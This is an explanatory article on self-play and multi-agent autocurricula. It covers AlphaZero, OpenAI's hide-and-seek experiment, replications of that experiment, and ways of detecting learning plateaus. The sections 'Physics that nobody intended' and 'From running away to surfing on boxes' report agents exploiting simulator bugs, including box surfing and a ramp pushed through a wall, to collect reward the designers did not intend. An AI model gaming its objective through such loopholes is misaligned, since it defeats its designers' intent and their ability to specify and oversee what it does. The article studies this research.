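# Emergent complexity and plateaus in multi-agent autocurricula

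## Self-play and the idea of an autocurriculum

A multi-agent autocurriculum is a sequence of challenges that learning agents create for one another by adapting. For example, when two programs play each other and one improves, the other faces a harder problem, without a teacher choosing or ordering the exercises. This machine learning idea borrows heavily from evolutionary biology, where the standard model is the arms race between competing species.

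Researchers used self-play before the term "autocurriculum" existed. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon, written at IBM, came close to the best human players after 1.5 million games against itself. Programs trained through self-play have since surpassed the strongest humans at Go and chess, and researchers have applied the method to simulated wrestling, team video games and language models. It remains an open question whether the pressure to improve keeps producing new skills or fades once agents have exhausted what a game offers.

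### Learning Go from an empty board

Most of the vocabulary is easiest to learn from Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 by 19 grid, and whoever controls more territory at the end wins. A program that learns the game by *reinforcement learning* acts, receives a number called the *reward*, and changes its behaviour to collect more of it. AlphaZero, which the AI laboratory DeepMind built for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), gets its reward only when a game ends, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. One complete game is an *episode*.

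An agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions, and Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the aim of training as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero's policy as a neural network that takes in the position and, in Go, gives a probability to each of 362 moves, one for every point on the grid and one for passing. Those moves are the game's *affordances*, the things an environment lets an agent do. Go has only two kinds, placing a stone and passing, while a simulated room with boxes may let an agent push, lock or climb things.

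In *self-play*, a learner's opponent is a copy or an earlier version of itself. AlphaZero starts with random network settings and plays both sides. Before each move it searches through 800 simulated continuations, using the network to decide which are worth following. Training then adjusts the network to bring its forecast of the winner closer to the actual result and its move probabilities closer to those the search produced. The adjusted network plays the next games. Training for Go took 21 million games and 34 hours. In AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor, the best version so far generated the training games, and a newer version replaced it only after winning 55 per cent of a test match against it. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, report that after three days of training the program won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

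Go is a *zero-sum game*, meaning that one player's gain always equals the other's loss. A *best response* is the strategy that does best against a given opponent. Invading the corners at once may be the best response to a beginner who never defends them, but the same invasion could fail badly against a master. Two strategies form a *Nash equilibrium* when each is a best response to the other, so neither player gains by changing alone. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, note that computing an equilibrium is generally intractable in complex games, and nobody has done it for full-size Go. Equilibrium still matters for training, because two learners that reached one would have no reason to change and would stop presenting each other with new challenges.

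Researchers mostly track progress with the *Elo rating*, a measure of relative playing strength calculated from wins and losses. If two players' ratings differ by d points, the stronger one's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), so a player rated 200 points higher should win about three games in four. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) reports a rating of 3,739 for the program that beat Lee Sedol and 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero after 40 days of training. By the formula, the older program would be expected to win about one game in 4,000 against AlphaGo Zero. Because ratings only compare players with one another, a rising curve shows that new versions beat old ones but not how far any of them is from perfect play.

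### One player, then two

Leibo, Hughes and two DeepMind colleagues coined the word "autocurriculum" in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (2019), which they call a manifesto and which reports no new experiment. It opens with a thought experiment in which someone sits alone at a Go board with only black stones, trying to surround as much territory as possible. The solution is a ring of 72 stones along the edge, which encloses the other 289 points. Once the player has found this by trial and error, there is nothing left to learn. But if a second player places a white stone after each black one, white's stones block black's expansion, and the same board and goal become a game that has occupied people for millennia.

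Leibo and his co-authors write that Go has enough "emergent complexity" to keep millions of minds busy. In work on learning agents, the phrase more narrowly means elaborate behaviour that the reward does not specify and that arises from the interaction of learners. AlphaGo Zero, for example, received a reward based only on who won, yet during training it rediscovered several joseki, the standard corner sequences of human experts, and later dropped some of them for variations of its own.

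Go is finite too, so adding a second player raises the ceiling enormously but does not remove it. The thought experiment shows that the extra difficulty comes from the other adaptive player, since nobody redesigned the board or wrote new exercises.

Leibo and colleagues see this as a response to a practical problem. If intelligence is the ability to adapt to many complex environments, then a lone learner's ability can rise only as fast as people supply new environments, which are slow to build, much like video games. They call this bottleneck the "problem problem". It has since become expensive. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research institute Epoch AI, describe the creation of tasks and environments as a key bottleneck for training language models. Their interviewees mostly put the price of a single task at $200 to $2,000, and one mentioned about $300,000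 for a good replica of a product like Slack. Tasks must also be neither too hard nor too easy, because if a model always fails or always solves a task, its attempts don't show which approach works better. Several interviewees wanted an initial pass rate of at least 2 or 3 per cent, and one suggested discarding a task once the rate reaches around 70 per cent.

Self-play automatically matches the difficulty to the learner's ability, since a recent copy of the learner is neither much too strong nor much too weak an opponent. This works only when the task is a contest. Filling in a spreadsheet has no natural opponent, which is one reason laboratories still pay people to write tasks.

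Leibo and colleagues use the term "exploration by exploitation" for the mechanism that is supposed to replace the human designer. A reinforcement learning agent normally has to trade off exploiting, which means taking the action that looks best so far, against exploring, which means trying one that looks worse in case it turns out better. Random exploration rarely finds complicated behavior, because a long useful sequence of actions almost never occurs by chance. When the other players are also learning, however, the value of the agent's current policy keeps changing. An opening that used to win starts to lose, so even an agent that only exploits is driven into positions it has never seen.

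A *challenge*, in their usage, is a change in how well one policy does compared with others. The change can be favourable, as when an animal reaches an uninhabited island and can forage in ways that competitors on the mainland had made useless. The learner must then work out both which strategy to adopt and how to carry it out with elementary actions. In Go, for example, a player who decides to give up a corner for influence in the centre still has to find the moves that achieve this. Innovation occurs, on this account, when a rival's change of strategy gets the learner to improve at carrying out a strategy where it would otherwise have stayed stuck.

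Usage has since widened. *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco, 2026) applies the word to a set-up in which a model that can process video watches recordings of the agents' matches in the strategy game StarCraft and recommends their next task. The agents form one team, and a separate component sets their problems rather than the agents setting them for each other. This is a different answer to the problem problem, and evidence for one approach does not carry over to the other.

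### Pressure from rivals and pressure from within

Leibo and colleagues use "adaptive unit" for anything that adapts, such as a learning program, a species or a society, and a unit may itself be made of smaller units. A unit can therefore face challenges from two sources. An *exogenous* challenge comes from outside the unit, typically from a rival at the same level. When a Go opponent changes strategy, the player's best response changes, and learning that new response may in turn change the opponent's.

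An *endogenous* challenge comes from conflict or poor coordination among a unit's own parts. The paper's biological example is cancer, in which cells that normally serve the body begin to multiply at its expense. In human groups the standard case is a shared fishery or pasture, where each user gains by taking a little more but all of them lose when the resource collapses. A community can respond with an *institution*, a system of rules or norms, such as penalties for overfishing. But enforcing the penalties takes effort, and everyone would prefer that somebody else did it, which creates a new dilemma of the same type. If the community hires watchmen, for example, someone must then make sure they do their job. The paper suggests that this regress may generate challenges of growing scope, and calls it a "no-free-lunch" property of social dilemmas.

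In some models the regress ends early, because punishing offenders takes little effort, because many people coordinate to do it together, or because a bad reputation in one activity follows a person into others. The paper argues that monitoring often takes a lot of effort, that coordination takes effort too, and that a reputation system gives cheats something new to falsify. These points are reasonable for fisheries, but the support is thinner for artificial agents. The paper cites an earlier simulation in which some agents learned to punish others for overusing a shared resource, but this shows only a first institution, not a chain of them. It also lists the formal statement of the no-free-lunch property among its open questions.

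Team games combine both sources. Teammates have to coordinate, and the opposing team punishes them when they fail to. The authors expect such outside competition to align the interests of a group's members.

### Whether the challenges continue

The 2019 paper is more cautious than its reputation suggests, and states that interacting learners are not guaranteed to keep producing novel challenges. In rock-paper-scissors, each adaptation only brings back an earlier problem, and the paper says that a curriculum of this kind "endlessly chases its own tail". A learner can also fall into such a cycle by forgetting how to beat a strategy that died out long ago, which can then return and win. The usual precaution is *population training*, in which the learner faces a large and varied pool of opponents, including old versions, instead of only the latest one.

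Where the game has few strategies, they expect the process to settle near a Nash equilibrium. They are more hopeful about Go and chess, where they say self-play does seem able to keep generating innovations. Their evidence is that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero kept changing their preferred openings during training. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a change of openings need not be an increase in skill, and training runs of days or weeks are too short to show whether the process has no limit or just hasn't reached it yet. They also mention a study that found rock-paper-scissors relations between versions of AlphaGo and an older Go program, so even in Go, progress did not produce a simple ranking from weakest to strongest.

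For innovations to build on one another, on their account, something has to hold on to them. Other animals live with autocurricula too, and yet only humans accumulated technology on a large scale. The authors attribute this to an exceptionally long cultural memory, and they describe two feedback loops, each of which pairs a source of challenges with a ratchet that keeps the gains:

- In the *cumulative culture loop*, a growing population competes for limited resources, and the competition prompts innovation. People copy what works, the population grows further, and a larger population is less likely to lose a skill through the death of its last expert.
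- In the *self-domestication loop*, groups punish aggressive members, and over generations people become more tolerant of strangers. Tolerance leaves room for better communication and eventually language, which makes it easier to agree on whom to punish and so to maintain institutions.

The cumulative culture loop can run only until the population reaches what its environment can carry and no further innovation gets around that limit. Both loops are hypotheses about human history, and the paper also left open how to reproduce them in software. Two later papers provide evidence that a ratchet can work in software. *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (2024) reports that reinforcement-learning agents that balanced learning from others with learning on their own accumulated skill over generations, and outperformed agents that had the same total experience in a single lifetime. *The Ratchet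 Effect in Silico* (2025) describes a mixed group of language models that kept a solution only if every peer verified it, stored it in a shared memory and then trained on the result. It reports cumulative gains on four reasoning benchmarks. Neither paper settles how long the gains last, because a group can outperform single-lifetime learners and still level off a few generations later.

In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) start, like the 2019 paper, from the lone agent that stops learning once it has mastered its task. They then argue that an autocurriculum could in theory grow without bound, "limited only by the strategy space of the environment and the agents' learning capacities". Their experiments test only whether agents that share "genes" cooperate in simple two-player dilemmas, so the arms race they hope for remains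 a conjecture. Any actual environment has a particular set of affordances, and any network has a particular size, so progress may reach these limits quite soon. Cycles and forgetting could stop it even earlier, leaving much of the game unexplored. The question is therefore whether the sequence of challenges continues when learners train against one another, and if it stops, why.

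## Hide-and-seek: six stages of new strategy

The best-known experiment on this question is a game of hide-and-seek. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Bowen Baker and six colleagues at OpenAI gave two teams of simulated agents opposite goals and trained them against each other for hundreds of millions of games. The term "autocurricula" comes from Leibo and colleagues. The agents went through six stages of strategy, and in most of them they used boxes and ramps as tools, although the reward depended only on who could see whom.

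### The rules and the training

One to three hiders play against one to three seekers. An episode lasts 240 time steps, and for the first 40 per cent (96 steps) the seekers cannot move and nobody earns any reward. The hiders can use this preparation phase to run away or rearrange the playground. In each of the remaining 144 steps, the hiders receive +1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers receive the opposite. Even a well-hidden hider loses a point when a teammate is seen, so teammates have a reason to coordinate. The only other reward term is a penalty for going too far outside the play area.

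The playground holds three to nine boxes, some of them long, and two ramps. The simulator places walls and rooms at random for each episode. An agent can move in any direction, turn, grab and drag a nearby object, or lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. An agent sees only what is in front of it and not blocked from view, and it has no map.

The team trained the agents by self-play with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes a policy in small steps to keep one unlucky batch of experience from ruining it. OpenAI notes that the same algorithms and infrastructure had trained OpenAI Five, its team of agents for the video game Dota 2. Unlike AlphaZero, the agents do not search through possible continuations before they move. Each one acts on its own observations and memory, so teammates cannot pool what they see.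 The agents share one set of network weights, but the team also tried separate weights for each agent and still saw all six stages, after more episodes.

A second network, the *value function*, estimates how much future reward an agent will get from the current situation. Training compares this estimate with what happened and reinforces the actions that did better than expected. The team gave the value function the full state of the playground, including objects and opponents behind walls. The agents don't use it during play, so it gives them no unfair knowledge.

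### From running away to surfing on boxes

In the first stage, the seekers learn to chase and the hiders learn to run away. Neither team needs the boxes and ramps, which are mostly obstacles.

After about 25 million episodes, the hiders start building forts. During the preparation phase they drag boxes together or against existing walls, lock them in place and wait inside. Hiders in a closed fort can win every remaining step of the episode, which makes the seekers' skill at chasing nearly useless. The forts are an exogenous challenge for the seekers, in Leibo and colleagues' sense.

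After another 75 million episodes, the seekers learn to push a ramp against the fort, run up it and jump over the wall. This is probably slow to find by trial and error because the reward comes only at the end of the sequence. A seeker that moves a ramp halfway to the fort gets the same −1 as one that stands still.

The hiders learn a counter after only about 10 million more episodes. Before they build the fort, they drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there. They already knew how to drag and lock things, so they only had to do the same with the ramps, whereas the seekers had needed to learn a whole new routine.

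Baker and colleagues had expected this fourth stage to be the last, because the seekers seemed to have no tool left, but at about 380 million episodes in total the seekers found a way around it. A locked ramp cannot be moved, but an agent can still climb it. The seekers drag an unlocked box to the ramp, climb up, step onto the box and ride it to the fort, where they can see over the wall. The team called this *box surfing*. In the sixth stage the hiders learn to lock every unneeded box before building their fort.

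Going by the rounded dates, ramp defence appeared at about 110 million episodes, and the seekers then went about 270 million episodes without a new strategy, more than twice as long as all the training up to then. Someone who stopped the run at 300 million episodes would have reported four stages and concluded that no more were coming, so a plateau alone is poor evidence that new strategies have stopped emerging.

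The reward curve does not identify the stages very well either. If both teams improve by the same amount, each team's average reward stays the same, as it would if neither had learned anything. The researchers therefore also tracked how far the agents moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked, and plotted these statistics for three independent training runs. OpenAI acknowledges in its post that such measures have weaknesses. For example, total movement does not show where an object went, and an Elo rating does not show whether a new version wins through a new strategy or better execution of a familiar one.

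### Physics that nobody intended

Box surfing works because the simulator's movement action applies a force to the agent's own body, whether or not the agent is standing on the ground. A seeker on top of a box can grab it and push itself forward, and the box moves with it. A real person standing on a cart can't drive it across a room by pulling on it, because the pull on the cart and the reaction on the person's body cancel out. Baker told the online magazine Inverse that the researchers "were probably the most surprised to see box surfing emerge".

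Agents found other loopholes of this kind. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of unexpected AI behaviour, describes an early version of the playground that had no outer boundary. The hiders learned to win every time by holding a movable wall between themselves and the seekers and running backwards for the rest of the episode. The researchers stopped this by adding walls around the play area, and they also added the penalty for leaving it. In the bounded version, the hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at the exact angle that made it pass through the outer wall, out of the seekers' reach.

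Box surfing exploits a simulator bug, but I would still count the fifth stage as evidence of competitive pressure. The seekers found this long and unlikely sequence of actions only because an easier one had stopped working. The learning algorithm has no information about which behaviours the designers wanted, so within the game there is little difference between using a ramp to get over a wall and using a badly modelled push.

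The number of stages depends on which loopholes the team closed. The researchers fixed the endless floor but left the movement action as it was. If they had fixed both, the sequence would presumably have ended with ramp defence, as they first expected. OpenAI's post says the agents found strategies "we did not know our environment supported".

### What the progression depended on

The paper's appendix shows that the number of stages varied with the amount of randomisation. All six appeared when the playground had randomly placed walls, but without walls only four or two did, depending on what else the researchers held fixed. In the less varied versions, the hiders sometimes settled for a cruder strategy of running away with a box as a movable shield, much like the one from the unbounded playground.

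A likely reason is that walls make the first step towards a fort much easier. A hider in a room with one doorway can close it with a single box, whereas a hider on an open floor has to enclose itself on every side before the boxes help much. Varying the layout between episodes also matters, because a policy trained on only one layout can succeed with a single memorised routine.

Batch size also mattered. PPO calculates each policy update from a batch of recorded play, and the team's default batch held 64,000 stretches of ten steps each. With this batch size, the agents needed 132.3 million episodes of 240 steps to reach ramp defence, or 31.7 billion frames, which took 34 hours. The episode count is somewhat higher than the 110 million that the rounded dates add up to. Larger batches greatly shortened the training time, but the number of episodes needed was nearly the same for all batches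 of 32,000 or more. With batches of 16,000 and 8,000, the agents did not reach ramp defence within the episodes the team allowed.

These failed runs had the same rules, reward and objects as the successful ones, so the environment cannot explain why they stopped progressing early. Small batches give a noisier estimate of which actions helped, and that noise can hide a rare success with a ramp. A longer run might still have reached the later stages, since the team only tested a fixed number of episodes.

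The value function that sees the whole state had a similar effect. When the team limited it to the agent's own observations, the agents failed to progress through the stages with the computing power available. The number of episodes the agents needed also depended heavily on seemingly minor choices in the game's design, such as the minimum number of long boxes and whether locks belong to a team or to the individual agent who set them.

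To find out how much the opponents contributed, the team also trained agents without competition, using *count-based exploration*, which rewards an agent for reaching situations it has rarely been in. When the counts covered only the positions of the boxes, the agents moved boxes around without any apparent purpose. When the counts covered everything a hide-and-seek agent observes, the agents did even less of interest with the objects. The agents built no shelters in either case. The team concludes that competition will scale better than this kind of curiosity as environments become larger. The comparison supports that conclusion for this playground, but it relies on people to judge which behaviour looks purposeful, and the team acknowledged that such judgements get harder as environments grow.

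### Skills that mostly stayed in the game

For a more objective measure, the team tested *transfer* by training the hide-and-seek agents further on five small single-agent tasks. It compared them with agents previously trained by count-based exploration and with agents that started from random weights.

| Task | What the agent has to do | Result of hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch boxes slide out of view and say how many went left and how many right | Slightly worse than count-based exploration |
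| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the starting point | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Sequential lock | Lock several boxes in an order it has to discover, using ramps to get between rooms | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Construction from blueprint | Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final reward as random weights, reached slightly more slowly |

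The last row is the most surprising. These agents had built shelters in millions of episodes, but they had no advantage over a beginner in building one around a cylinder. According to OpenAI's post, the agents could clearly move objects precisely, but could not use this skill in another context after a small amount of extra training. The researchers suspect that the networks store their skills in an entangled form. On this view, the agents mostly carry over a general ability to make sense of the scene (where objects are, what is behind what), which helps a little on some of the tasks. Reusing a skill such as building would be much harder.

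The team then repeated the tests with policies saved at each stage of the hide-and-seek training. If the autocurriculum built general abilities, later policies should do better on every task. They did improve on the tasks that require navigating and remembering a location. But on the manipulation tasks, policies from before any tool use did about as well as policies that had mastered forts and ramps. The six stages therefore show growing skill at hide-and-seek but are a poor guide to how well the agents handle boxes in general.

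These results are weaker evidence against emergent skill than they may appear, because all five tasks came from the same team and simulator, and retraining a network is only one way to bring out what it has learned. Still, these tests are the only quantitative check on the agents' abilities outside the game, and they gave little evidence of emergent skill.

### Food in the playground

The researchers also changed the game to see whether different objectives would lead to different behaviour. One variant added food to hide-and-seek, and another required the agents to protect food. The researchers expected the hiders to build large forts to guard the food, but they did not. The agents did use tools in these variants, which the researchers count as further support for multi-agent training.

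The result fits the rest of the experiment, in which competition pushes agents towards whatever wins with the least learning. A large structure takes more boxes, more preparation time and closer teamwork than a small one, so an incentive to build bigger was not enough when an easier solution still worked.

### Later attempts

Several groups have since returned to the game. The closest replication is part of *SRL* (2023), a paper about software for running reinforcement learning on large computer clusters. Yi Wu, one of Baker's co-authors, also worked on it. The group used the same environment settings, network and PPO settings as OpenAI, and its agents reached ramp defence up to five times faster. It then doubled the size of the playground but kept the episode length the same, so the hiders had to find and lock things over a larger area in the same 96 steps. Training took almost twice as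 long on equal hardware, and a run on more than 15,000 processor cores and 32 graphics processors halved that time. The paper describes the 2019 result as four stages and measures progress only up to the fourth, so it confirms the first part of the sequence but does not test box surfing.

A simpler version of the game also ends after four stages. In *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023), two hiders face one seeker in a square playground with a single room, one box and one ramp. The hiders need the only box to block the door, so the seeker has no box to surf on.

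In *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023) set out to replicate the strategies with agents that can fly. They left out ramps, because a flying agent doesn't need one, and their agents learned to chase and to build forts. They report that forts appeared after 2.3 million steps, compared with about 25 million for OpenAI. The comparison is wrong because OpenAI's figure counts episodes of 240 steps each, or about 6 billion steps in total. The hiders also discovered less on their own, because they earned a reward for closing a door or window and worked through four levels of difficulty that the researchers had designed. In a run without these levels, the hiders only learned to run away.

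The most recent version uses a pretrained model instead of a network trained from scratch. In *AgentGarten* (2026), a technical report from the group MirroS, one hider and one seeker take turns in a similar playground, which they see only as images. They act by writing short Python programs. The model's weights stay fixed, but after every round of five games, each side reviews them and adds notes to a written playbook that it consults in the next round. The hider built a shelter by round 4, and the seeker used a ramp to cross a wall by round 10, after no more than 50 games. OpenAI's agents needed about 100 million episodes to learn to use ramps this way.

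The *AgentGarten* team warns that this is not a direct comparison of learning efficiency, since its model already had general knowledge of ramps, walls and hiding before the first game. The model's training data may even have included accounts of the OpenAI experiment, which was widely reported. The model still had to learn how to carry out the plan with the controls it had. The report covers one recorded run and mentions no ramp defence, so it shows a much faster route to the third stage and no progress beyond it.

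None of these projects reports reaching the fifth stage, let alone a seventh. They provide little evidence about whether a seventh exists, because none reports training the original game past ramp defence. The main evidence is still OpenAI's run of nearly 500 million games.

Baker and colleagues describe the space of strategies in their environment as "inherently bounded" and think that the environment will probably not produce more than six stages in its present form. This is plausible because, once the hiders have locked both ramps and every spare box in the sixth stage, the seekers have no object left to move and cannot undo the locks. A further stage would need a new affordance, and the researchers released their code partly so that others could add some. They had earlier predicted that ramp defence would be the last stage, but two more followed.

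## What counts as a plateau and how to detect one

A plateau is a period in which training continues but no new skill appears. Plateaus are easy to misjudge, as the long wait for box surfing in hide-and-seek shows. At least five situations can look like a plateau.

| Situation | What happens in training | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustion | The agents already use every affordance that matters, or they have reached a Nash equilibrium | New objects or rules |
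| Cycling | The agents drop strategies and later rediscover them | A wider pool of opponents |
| Disengagement | One side wins every game, so neither side gets a signal that separates better play from worse | Easier opponents or a finer score |
| Limited learner | A better strategy exists, but the agents explore too little, have too small a network or train too briefly to find it | More exploration, a larger network or more computing power |
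| Misleading measure | The agents are improving, but the chosen statistic does not register it | A different measure |

Only exhaustion means that the agents have nothing more to learn from the game. It can mean that they have reached an equilibrium or that they have made use of everything in the environment. One can happen without the other, since agents at an equilibrium may ignore an object in the room if using it would not increase their reward. A cycle is a plateau only in a loose sense, because the agents' behaviour keeps changing as they relearn earlier strategies.

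### Why the reward cannot tell them apart

In any zero-sum game, including hide-and-seek, a flat average reward can mean that both sides are improving equally or that neither is improving. A team's reward can even fall while the team is learning. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* notes that the hiders' reward kept falling after they learned to lock the boxes to stop seekers from surfing on them, probably because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock every box.

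The same difficulty arose earlier in research on *coevolution*, the evolutionary counterpart of self-play. Two populations of programs compete, and members with higher scores, or *fitness*, leave more offspring, which differ from their parents by small random changes. A member's fitness depends on the opponents of its own generation. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, call graphs of fitness over time "effectively meaningless", because the scores at generation 10 and generation 100 come from different opponents. A win rate of 60 per cent in both generations is compatible with steady progress, a cycle or random drift.

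An Elo rating can keep rising during a plateau if it is based only on matches between successive versions. Suppose a program cycles through three strategies, each of which beats the previous one in three games out of four. Every change then adds about 200 points to its rating. After three changes the program is back at its original strategy with a rating about 600 points higher, which implies that it should beat its former self in 97 per cent of games, when it would in fact win half.

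### The numbers game

In *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, Watson and Pollack (2001) invented toy games for studying these failures, in which the researcher can see the true level of skill. In the simplest game, an individual is a whole number from 0 to 100, and the higher number wins. The algorithm receives only wins and losses, while the researcher can read the numbers.

In *Co-evolutionary Design II*, a University of Leeds lecture, Noble describes two versions of a co-evolutionary setup with populations of 25. When each individual played 15 members of the other population, both populations reached the maximum. When each played only one, the populations periodically disengaged, meaning that neither gave the other anything to learn from.

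For example, suppose population B has five members at each of the numbers 50, 51, 52, 53 and 54. A member of population A with the number 52 beats ten of these 25, or 40 per cent, and a member with 48 beats none. Against 15 random opponents, the 52 wins six times on average and has only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of winning none, so selection nearly always favours it over the 48. Against a single random opponent, the 52 scores zero 60 per cent of the time, leaving it tied with the 48. Selection in A is then mostly luck, and A can easily fall behind.

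Suppose A slips to between 44 and 48. Every member of A now loses to every member of B, whether it plays one opponent or 15. A member of A at 48 scores no better than one at 44, and a member of B at 54 scores no better than one at 50, so parents are chosen at random in both populations. If each number is the count of ones in a string of 100 binary digits, random changes also pull high numbers down. At 80, for example, flipping one random digit lowers the number four times out of five. B can therefore get worse while the recorded result stays at 100 per cent to 0, until the populations overlap again and selection resumes.

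The other versions give each individual ten numbers from 0 to 10 instead of one, so the best possible individual has ten 10s. In one version, two players are compared only at the position where their numbers differ most, and the higher number wins. A player with one 9 and nine 2s beats a player with ten 5s, because the 9 differs from 5 by four and the 2s differ by only three. It wins even though its numbers add up to 27 and its opponent's add up to 50. Noble reports that this rule led populations to specialise on a few numbers at a time and that no real generalists evolved.

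A third rule decides the contest on the number where the players are most alike, and here relative scoring goes badly wrong. Two numbers per player are enough to show it:

| Player | Numbers | Total | Beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 6 | 7 | B, by 6 to 5 on the second number |
| B | 4 and 5 | 9 | C, by 5 to 4 on the second number |
| C | 2 and 4 | 6 | A, by 2 to 1 on the first number |

A population that starts as B and moves to whatever beats its current opponents goes to A, then to C, then back to B, and the cycle repeats. Although each move wins, the total falls from 9 at B to 7 at A and 6 at C. Noble points out that selection itself can drive quality down in this game, so the decline is not just random drift.

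Disengagement also occurs in less artificial settings. In *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm*, Miconi and Channon evolved simulated creatures that compete for control of a box. In early experiments, one population would find a fairly effective method while the other was still poorly adapted, and soon every creature in the weaker population was losing every contest. Selection then had no differences in results to act on, and evolution became random drift. They solved this by pitting two members of the same population against a common opponent and comparing how close each came to the box. Even when both lose, one usually loses by less, which is enough to guide selection. The method needs a graded score, so it would not work where the only result is a win or a loss.

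Hide-and-seek has some of this protection because the reward accumulates over 144 steps, so a seeker that spots a hider for ten of them scores higher than one that never does. Against a closed fort, however, all seekers that stay outside score the same. The 75 million episodes the seekers needed to discover ramps may therefore have been a period of partial disengagement, which ended because the seekers still had a weak signal.

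### Matches against the past

A direct way to check for progress is to save copies of the agents during training and have later versions play earlier opponents. Cliff and Miller introduced this for coevolution in 1995, using simulated pursuers and evaders. After the run, the best pursuer of generation 5 plays the best evaders of generations 0 through 5, and so on for every generation. Each result becomes a shaded cell in a grid. Under steady progress, an agent beats older opponents by wider margins. In a regular cycle, an agent beats recent opponents but loses to some from further back, which produces diagonal bands in the grid.

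Cartlidge and Bullock looked at 22 published grids and found that eight showed progress, four showed none and ten were an irregular patchwork that they call "tartan". None had regular bands. In experiments with rock-paper-scissors, they showed that irregular cycles and random drift can both produce this patchwork, which some researchers had taken as a sign of cycling. They recommend using the grids only alongside a game-specific analysis, such as a record of which moves each population favours.

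Bader-Natal and Pollack, in *A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution*, attribute part of the difficulty of monitoring coevolution to saving only the best individual of each generation, which provides little information about the rest. They instead save every individual, average the results of all pairings and compare the newest population with the oldest one in the archive. On numbers games and rock-paper-scissors, this method distinguished arms races, disengagement and cycling. By their formulas, however, analysing a run of 500 generations with 25 individuals on each side takes about 156 million games, compared with 275,000 if only the best are saved. Saving every tenth generation cuts the 156 million to about 1.6 million.

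Archives can also show when evolution has settled down. In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, Miconi and Channon ran tournaments between the champions of every tenth generation of a 500-generation run. From about generation 120, the champions of one population mostly beat and lost to the same opponents as their predecessors, and the researchers concluded that evolution had settled on one type of creature and was only fine-tuning it. This is stronger evidence of a plateau than a flat reward curve because the comparison holds the opponents fixed.

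Shi, Xie and Li (2025), in *Governing Strategic Dynamics*, also propose using this idea during training. They score new individuals against "marker" individuals kept across generations, so that a change in the current opponents distorts the scores less.

### Matches against strangers

An agent that beats its ancestors may still lose to new opponents. Simione and Nolfi (2019) distinguish *local* progress against current opponents, *historical* progress against past opponents, and *global* progress against new ones. An archive of a single run can only show local and historical progress. They wrote that earlier competitive coevolution experiments had shown no long-term global progress and had mostly ended in cycles.

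Miconi and Channon describe a predator-and-prey experiment in which Nolfi and Floreano trained some agents against every earlier champion and others against only the latest. The agents trained against every earlier champion became better at beating their own ancestors, but in some conditions they lost to the other group because they had adapted to the history of one particular run. Miconi and Channon therefore also tested their creatures against opponents from separate runs.

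A stricter test is to freeze the agent and train a new opponent solely to beat it. Because the frozen agent no longer adapts, the opponent faces an ordinary learning problem and can move towards a best response. In a symmetric game, where two equilibrium players would each win half the time, a new opponent that wins 90 per cent of games proves that the agent is far from equilibrium. Strategies that beat the agent still exist, but self-play has stopped finding them. If the new opponent fails, this is much weaker evidence that the agent is near equilibrium, since the opponent may have the same trouble with exploration as the agents in the original run.

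### Changing the learner, the world or the task

Researchers can test whether the learner is the limit by keeping the game the same and giving the agents a larger network, bigger batches, more exploration or more time. If new strategies then appear, the game was not the limit. OpenAI's batch-size experiment was a test of this kind. An easier test is to compare several independent runs. If one run gets further than the rest, something other than the environment stopped the others.

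The opposite experiment keeps the learner the same and adds an object or a rule, or enlarges the space. Renewed progress doesn't prove that the old environment was used up, because a new object may be easier to learn about than the strategies still undiscovered in the old environment. A lack of progress is more informative, because agents that cannot exploit an obviously useful new tool probably have a learning problem or have disengaged.

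Transfer tasks can reveal progress that game statistics miss. An agent's results in the game may be flat while it is still getting better at something else, such as remembering where it has been. In hide-and-seek, however, the manipulation results did not follow the stages of strategy, so neither a flat nor a rising transfer score would establish whether the agents had found a new strategy in the game.

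### Hide-and-seek at episode 300 million

The observer who stops the hide-and-seek run at 300 million episodes wrongly concludes that no new strategy will follow. By then the agents have gone about 190 million episodes without a new strategy, two and a half times their longest earlier gap.

Matches against saved opponents would probably not have corrected the mistake. Hiders that lock the ramps should beat old seekers that depend on them, which would suggest that strategies were not cycling, and the most recent versions would look similar. A new seeker trained against the frozen hiders would have had to learn about ramps and then discover box surfing, so it would most likely have failed within 100 million episodes, given how long the original seekers needed. Larger batches would probably have saved time but not episodes. The manipulation tasks would not have helped either.

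Examining the remaining affordances would have been more useful. At 300 million episodes, the seekers could still move any box the hiders had left unlocked and climb a locked ramp. The agents had not found a use for these actions, but nobody had shown that the actions were useless. A researcher could have tested this by temporarily rewarding seekers for climbing onto things, then removing the reward to see whether any new behaviour survived.

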